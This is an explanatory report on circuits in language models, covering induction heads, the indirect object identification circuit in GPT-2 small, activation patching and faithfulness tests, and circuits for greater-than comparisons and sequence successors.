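# Circuits found in language models: from indirect object identification to facts, reasoning, planning and code

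## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internals. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure but do not write the algorithm. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, with no explanation of what they do. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope it will help people explain and eventually anticipate unsafe behaviour in language models.

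The best-known circuit in a language model supplies the missing name at the end of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always scores it above "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of that preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Readers need some basic facts about transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, to understand what such a claim means and what would count against it.

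### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Only the differences between logits determine the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). Most circuit research therefore measures a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

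The model first converts each token into a vector, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each component added to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step at the end.

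The layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer transforms the information at a single token position. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and the heads do the moving of information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two independent operations, each with its own matrix. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") gives each earlier position j a score,

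s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j,

and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") fixes what moves once the weights are set, so that the head adds

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

to the stream at position i. In short, QK settles where a head attends and OV settles what it copies from there.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but researchers have had much less success explaining them than attention heads. One reason is that networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is in French". Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers the neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions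 a hundred to one. Features then have to share space, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Attention heads are coarser units but often easier to name, and the early language-model circuits consist mainly of heads.

### The induction circuit

A language model can be viewed as a graph. Its nodes are the model's components (attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or features), and each edge is the influence of one component's output on a later component's input. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, so testing a proposed circuit means checking whether it is responsible for that behaviour.

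The smallest instructive example of a circuit has two kinds of node and one important edge. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, where it continues repeated text by predicting [B] after [A][B]...[A]. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat", so the circuit predicts "sat".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "sat" attends one place back and copies "cat" into the residual stream there. The stream at "sat" now holds its own token and a record of the token before it.
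2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "cat" forms its query from the current token. Its QK matrix gives a high score to positions whose recorded predecessor matches that query, so its attention lands on "sat".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at that position and so raises the logit of "sat".

The edge runs from the previous-token head's output into the induction head's keys. A one-layer model cannot contain this edge, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Heads in one-layer models copy tokens, but only to places where training statistics make them plausible. When the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

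This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it should also work on nonsense. On sequences of random tokens repeated three times, the heads did attend where the account predicts. Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. They multiplied the matrices along the path from input tokens to output logits to check whether the product copies. A copying matrix maps combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in the matrix that matches tokens and in the one that copies them. This is strong evidence but not quite proof, since a matrix can copy on average and still lower the logits of some tokens it should raise. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and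 colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple structure in the weights of such heads. It proves that training a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance.

Weights are much harder to read in large models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The paper's larger hypothesis was that these heads produce most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a prompt. The researchers rated their evidence as causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

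Later results support a part of that hypothesis. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its performance but stayed above chance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from, but correlated with, function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task that a prompt demonstrates. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies models of three to four billion parameters that learn arbitrary labels for sentences from a few examples. In these models, the heads that fetch the answer match on the class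 of a sentence (a complaint, say), whereas the original induction head matches on a literal token. The two-head circuit is well established in the toy models, but in larger ones it looks more like the simplest of a family of related circuits, and how much of in-context learning that family explains remains open.

### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, or switch it off, and see how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant. For the Mary-and-John task, they averaged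 over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is a duplicate. Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt.

Activation patching turns this last idea into an experiment on a pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is +4 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and saves all the internal activations, then runs the Louvre prompt but overwrites one MLP layer's output with the saved version. If the logit difference rises from −3 to +1.2, that layer's output has restored 4.2 of the 7 points between the two prompts, or 60 per cent. Researchers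 call this direction denoising, and it measures how far a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

In noising, the researcher does the reverse, running the Colosseum prompt and pasting in the layer's output from the Louvre prompt. The difference might fall from +4 to +2.6, a loss of only 20 per cent. The two figures do not conflict, because noising measures how much the behaviour depends on the component, and other layers that still carry information about the Colosseum can make up for much of the loss.

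A patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the experiment misses components that detect English or the need for a place name, because they give the same output on both. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would reveal the components that represent language. Ordinary patching also lets a change spread through every later layer. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes, such as from one head into the queries of another, which separates direct influence from influence that passes through a third component.

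Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because components add to it roughly linearly. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

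### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Showing that components matter individually does not establish that together they make up the mechanism. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a whole circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit with the components in K also removed.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
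- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of C. Circuit and model still behave alike when both lose the same parts.
- Minimality requires, for every component v in C, some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component makes a difference under some condition.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel and feed an OR, so the model gives the answer if either chain delivers it. Suppose also that the logit difference is 4 with one chain or both, and 0 with neither (the numbers are again invented). A researcher who finds only C₁ measures F(M) = 4 and F(C₁) = 4, which is perfect faithfulness even though half of the mechanism is missing. The completeness test detects the omission, because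 removing K = C₁ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 4. The example also shows why the minimality test needs the set K. When the circuit contains both chains, removing one component of C₁ doesn't change the score, because C₂ still delivers the answer. Once C₂ is out, removing the same component lowers the score from 4 to 0.

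Real models contain such structures. In one form of self-repair, some attention heads do little until a researcher ablates another head, then take over much of its work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that noising cannot recover every branch of an OR, because corrupting one branch has little effect while another still works. Denoising misses parts of an AND, because restoring one input has no effect without the rest. Most search methods use noising, and most also favor small circuits. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one branch of each OR, so such a search tends to discard the others.

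Completeness also takes a lot of computation to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test in its place, removing the whole circuit from the model to see whether performance collapses. Minimality is ambiguous too, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out. A circuit may fail without any single component yet still work without several of them, so checking components one by one can make a circuit with unnecessary components appear minimal.

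A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the details of the ablation behind it. Some researchers report a normalised ratio, the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score, which is how the 60 per cent above was calculated. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent on this measure. The choice of replacement values can matter more than the formula. When Gao and Gao kept only their circuit's heads at the final position and replaced the others with averages over ordinary text, the model's margin for the right label fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish the circuit from either. With replacements from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger version of the circuit kept about 60 per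 cent of the margin, while a random set of similar size kept far less.

### Four levels of understanding

The word "circuit" covers anything from a list of important heads to an algorithm that someone has read off the weights. The field has no standard grades for the difference, so this report uses a scale of its own:

- Located: researchers know which components matter for the behaviour.
- Described: each of those components has a known role.
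- Tested: the account survives completeness tests and correctly predicts the effect of interventions.
- Derived from the weights: the matrices themselves show why the components behave as they do.

The induction circuit reaches the last level in two-layer models without MLP layers. Almost no circuit in a full-sized language model does, and how far a circuit gets up the scale depends a lot on the task chosen. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, a co-author of several of the papers above, counted "maybe three" published examples of well-understood circuits in language models and wrote that he wanted at least 20. He also described what makes a behaviour tractable. The answer should be a single token, so that there is only one prediction to explain. There should be a natural right answer and a natural wrong one, so that researchers can compare their logits. It helps if a person can write down an algorithm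 for the task, since that suggests hypotheses about what the components do. The pattern should also be common in training text, because a model gains more from devoting parameters to frequent patterns. The Mary-and-John task meets all four conditions. Nanda granted that the field's real interest lay in less cherry-picked problems, but he advised newcomers to start with the cherry-picked ones.

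## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object, because she receives the drink, and John is the subject. Predicting "Mary" is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, all of them single tokens. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so nearly all the remaining probability goes to other words.

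A person could do the task by finding all the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure.

### One prompt through the circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. For the Mary-and-John prompt, the circuit works as follows.

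1. At "went", previous-token heads attend one place back and record that "John" came before.
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", because the record there matches the current token. Both kinds of head write down that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward. Their output feeds into the queries of the name movers.
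4. Also at "to", name movers attend to the earlier names. The S-inhibition heads have steered them away from "John", so most of their attention lands on "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

Induction heads have an unusual role in this circuit: later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". In the original induction circuit, an induction head that attends to "went" predicts that "went" comes next.

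The last two classes of heads in the circuit are negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its logit, and backup name movers, which contribute little until researchers ablate the regular name movers.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records "John" at "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, and less cleanly 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
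| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
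| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | makes up for missing name movers |

### Path patching, from the logits backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads in roughly reverse order, starting from the output. They paired each prompt with one that has the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats in the second prompt, so it has no right answer. These pairs can be used to measure, for example, how head 9.9 directly affects the logits.

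1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with 9.9's output from the three-name prompt pasted in, and hold every other head at its saved original output. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Save the value that now arrives at the receiver, which in this case is the final residual stream at "to".
3. Run the original prompt one last time with that value pasted in at the receiver. Everything after the receiver computes normally, and the change in logit difference measures the importance of the path.

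Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. The researchers averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the logits as the receiver, patching any of the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching either negative name mover (10.7 or 11.10) raised it. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, patching identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The researchers did not trace the name movers' keys because they assumed that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys at "went" identified the previous-token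 heads.

Path patching shows that one component influences another but not what it does, so each class of heads needed its own tests. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The early heads behaved the same way on text without names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token.

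### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" through two kinds of signal. A token signal would carry the name and reduce attention to "John" wherever it appears, while a position signal would carry a position and reduce attention to whatever name appears there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. Replacing both names consistently with random ones preserves the position signal but destroys the token signal, while swapping "Mary" with the first "John" reverses the position signal and preserves the token signal.

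With a random token signal the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the position signal reversed it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". With both reversed it was −3.16, almost the mirror image of normal behaviour. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. It also seems to encode relative position, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because taking the signals from prompts with a longer opening barely changed the result (3.57 against 3.56).

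The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with altered positions caused at least 88 per cent of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads caused, while patching those same heads with a different name in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent.

### How the circuit did in its tests

With every other head ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87 per cent of the model's performance. The researchers did not ablate the MLP layers in this test, so the score reflects the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

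A much simpler "naive" circuit did at least as well. It has 13 heads and leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less clean ones, yet it missed the model's score by only 0.1, probably because its errors cancel. Removing both negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, so leaving them out can offset the loss of some useful heads.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found other heads that now wrote the answer, and kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other class. Four of these behave much like regular name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

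The completeness test removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. The resulting discrepancies between model and circuit were small for the full circuit and larger for the naive one, which is the main evidence that the additional heads belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues then ran a greedy search, building up sets one head at a time, to find those that produced the largest discrepancies. These reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, and on this test the full circuit did no better than the naive one. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The results show that the circuit is missing something, but Wang and colleagues could not identify it or say what such mixtures had in common.

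Every head passed the minimality test, some narrowly. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the corresponding increase was from 0.41 to 0.45, about 1 per cent of the model's normal logit difference.

The largest gap in the explanation is the role of the MLP layers. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later layer has little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so they do something essential that the circuit does not describe. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how an induction head produces a position signal. They did not have time to check in the weights that the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens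 and copy positions. On the four-level scale, the circuit is located and mostly described, and it passed some tests but clearly failed the hardest one.

### When both names occur twice

If the model finds "John" by noticing that the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4 per cent, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors. The result supports the account, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without it. But the model still got more than three quarters of the prompts that repeated "Mary" right, which the simple rule does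 not explain, because it would exclude both names.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" just before John hands over the drink, and in a longer version added another sentence about Mary. The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain, with a logit difference of 2.72 against the model's 2.12 when Mary's name appeared twice, and 3.17 against 1.23 when it appeared three times.

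The advantage was an artefact of the test. The original circuit includes routes into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. Running the circuit alone means ablating every other route, including the one from the second "Mary", which removes the information that interferes with the full model's prediction. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as strongly. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject.

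Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts with path patching and found the same 26 heads. They added 10 edges from the second "Mary" to the original 110, or 20 when "Mary" appears three times, and the resulting circuits had a little under 80 per cent of the model's logit difference. The set of heads therefore generalises to these prompts better than the rule used to explain it. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence, which they trace to previous-token head 2.2, which favours whichever name comes first.

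### Why some heads push against the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues gave a more specific explanation in *Copy Suppression* (2023), after studying one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit, which they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier parts predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. In the Mary-and-John prompt, the right answer is a name already in the text, so when the name movers predict it, head 10.7 lowers its logit too.

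The evidence comes partly from the weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the OV matrix puts the attended token among the ten that it suppresses most. For 95.7 per cent, a query made from the prediction of a token gives its highest attention score to that same token. The researchers then deleted everything the head does except these two operations. Let D_kept be the average change in the model's output probabilities (measured as KL divergence) after this deletion, and D_removed the change after ablating the head's whole direct effect. The share they explained is

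1 − D_kept / D_removed = 76.9 per cent,

measured over ordinary text and not only over IOI prompts. No other head in the circuit has an account this thorough, though the idealised queries in the weight analysis do not fully match what the head receives in practice.

Copy suppression also explains part of how the model compensates when the name movers are removed. Without them, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation to this. The backup heads supply another part, because they attend more to a name when the name movers haven't already copied it. It is still unclear which part of the name movers' output causes this change in attention, because removing the direction that encodes the prediction of "Mary" hardly affects most of the backup heads.

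Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation arises from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for all compensation.

### Different circuits for different word orders

The original circuit is an average over many prompts. Averaging may hide differences between prompts that name the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John") and prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. To trace why a head attends to a token, the method splits the head's QK matrix into separate directions and checks which earlier components write into them. It then removes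 the most influential of these contributions until the head no longer attends to that token.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names, and other changes of wording made little difference. Wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Name mover head 9.9 works in both GPT-2 clusters but receives different signals in each. When the subject comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", which causes 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, it cannot be the second item, and 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

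If this is right, the keys at the indirect object carry information about the task. Wang and colleagues assumed they did not, and so left them untraced. The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether the description fits better than chance. The method also stops at the MLP layers, so it does not fill the biggest gap in the original account.

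Franco and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the multilingual model mGPT, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits again clustered first by name order, then by language within each order. Circuits for different languages shared heads, but the signals passing between those heads often differed.

### The same kinds of head in larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for four of the head types in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which routes each token through a few of its 64 expert sub-networks. Xu selected heads by where they attend, ablated each group and measured how often the correct name was still the model's most probable next token. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

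| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Previous token | Induction | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different type of head comes out as most important in each model, and Xu concludes that researchers must work out the circuit afresh for every model. The advice is sensible, but the table does not show that the three models use different algorithms. In GPT-2 small the head types are successive stages of one process, and an ablation shows which stage is hardest to replace. Ablating GPT-2 small's name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5 per cent, so by this method they too would look unimportant. The name movers in Pythia 1B may have backups, as those in GPT-2 small do. Xu prefers the explanation that earlier layers have already determined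 the answer, and points out that removing a wider set of late heads did not hurt performance either. Yet removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy to 37.6 per cent and made the model favour the subject over the indirect object.

Whether the S-inhibition heads appear to matter also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, ablating them did not change accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore matter in all three models by at least one measure, so the models resemble GPT-2 small in this respect more than the table suggests.

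### How well does GPT-2 small do the task?

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 57 per cent of prompts and made it the top prediction on 13 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent and describes it as within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 per cent, so both lower results need explaining.

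The 79.7 per cent figure is probably lower mostly because of a difference in scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the prompt and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. "Mary" then has to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, whereas in the original measure it only has to be more probable than "John". Since the right name has an average probability of 49 per cent, we would expect many failures on the stricter test even from a model that almost never confuses the two people.

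The failures were also concentrated in prompts where someone gives "the keys". The model failed 42 of these 45 prompts, or 93.3 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the other 255. A plausible reason is that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house", which would count as a failure even though "Mary" still outranks "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not report the wrong words, so this is a guess. They first suspected a feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but removing it from the model's activations slightly lowered accuracy on those prompts, from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

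Scoring can't explain Xu's 57 per cent, because Xu compared the two names in the same way as Wang and colleagues. The sentence can't explain it either, because it differs from one of the original templates only in beginning with "When" instead of "After". Nainani and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.48 on their own 200 standard prompts, very close to the original 3.56. On the stricter test, Xu's 13 per cent is also far below the 79.7 per cent that Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported. Xu's paper gives no cause, but one possible cause is tokenization. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models and does not say whether they are also single tokens for GPT-2. A name that splits into several tokens would spoil the comparison. Until someone reruns those prompts, the 57 per cent looks more like a measurement error than a reason to doubt that GPT-2 small can do the task.

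## Circuits for other short tasks

In the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small only has to copy a name from the prompt, so attention heads can do most of the computation. In other short tasks, such as giving a later year or the next month, the answer is not in the prompt. Circuits for these tasks show more clearly what the MLP layers do. Comparing the circuits also shows how much a model reuses the same heads for different tasks.

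### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model reads the start year as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Many answers are right, so they measured the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones:

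probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

Here YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit year y. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 prompts.

The path patching experiments used a second prompt in which the start year ends in 01. When patched with activations from this prompt, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises that of years after 01, so the model gives more probability to invalid years. The resulting circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers.

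1. At the final "17", heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream.
2. MLP 8 reads the start year and acts mainly through the later MLPs.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after 32.
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after 32, which limits how long the war can last.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, which suggests that they find the start year by attending to the "32" that followed the earlier "17". Copying alone would give the wrong answer, because these heads raise the logit of "32" itself. The MLPs have to turn "32" into a preference for all larger numbers.

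Inside MLP 10, only a few of the 3,072 neurons matter much, and none of them computes greater-than. A neuron's output weights fix which years it raises and lowers, and the prompt changes only how strongly it does so. The layer's direct contribution to the logit of year y is therefore a sum,

Σ_n a_n(YY) w_n(y),

where a_n(YY) is the activation of neuron n for the start year and w_n(y) is its fixed effect on year y. The sum can have a cut-off that moves. Suppose that one neuron raises the years 34 to 66 and another raises 67 to 99. If both fire for a start year of 33 and only the second fires for 66, the cut-off follows the start year. In GPT-2 small, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough greater-than, and adding more sharpens it. Researchers have since rebuilt this circuit with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret.

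To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 prompt to everything outside it. The probability difference was still 72.7 per cent, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they instead fed the 01 prompt only to the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient, and the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

They could not establish why the neurons fire for the right start years. The vectors that reach the MLPs lie in order of year, but the comparison seems to depend little on this order, since ablating the dimensions that show it hardly affected performance. Even removing all the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output only reduced the probability difference to 64.7 per cent.

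The circuit also works on some other prompts, keeping 88.9 per cent of the model's performance on a sentence about a price range from "$ 17YY to $ 17". If the prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small wrongly predicts later years, using the same components. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it wrongly repeats YY, but uses different heads and MLPs. The wording seems to trigger the circuit whether or not a larger number makes sense. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general rule, since the MLPs may hold a lookup table of which years come later.

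### Continuing a sequence

Pythia-1.4B completes "If this is January, the next is" with "February". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, traced this ability to attention heads that turn a token into the next item of its list, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They identified these heads from the weights, by calculating what a head would write if it attended entirely to a token t:

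logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U converts the result into logits. The test used eight ordered lists, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for a token if the next item gets a higher logit than anything else in the list, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

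One head can handle so many lists because the first MLP layer represents their items in a common format. The vector for item i of list s is approximately v_i + v_s, where v_i encodes the position and v_s encodes the list. Gould and colleagues combined the position part of the Roman numeral III with the list part of "Monday" and got "Wednesday", although they had not used Roman numerals to fit the method. The method failed on I, V and X because the model treats them as letters of the alphabet.

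They then looked for features in these vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. The most important features corresponded to the position's last digit. One of them is present in "2", "32", "twelve", "second" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head produce "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months.

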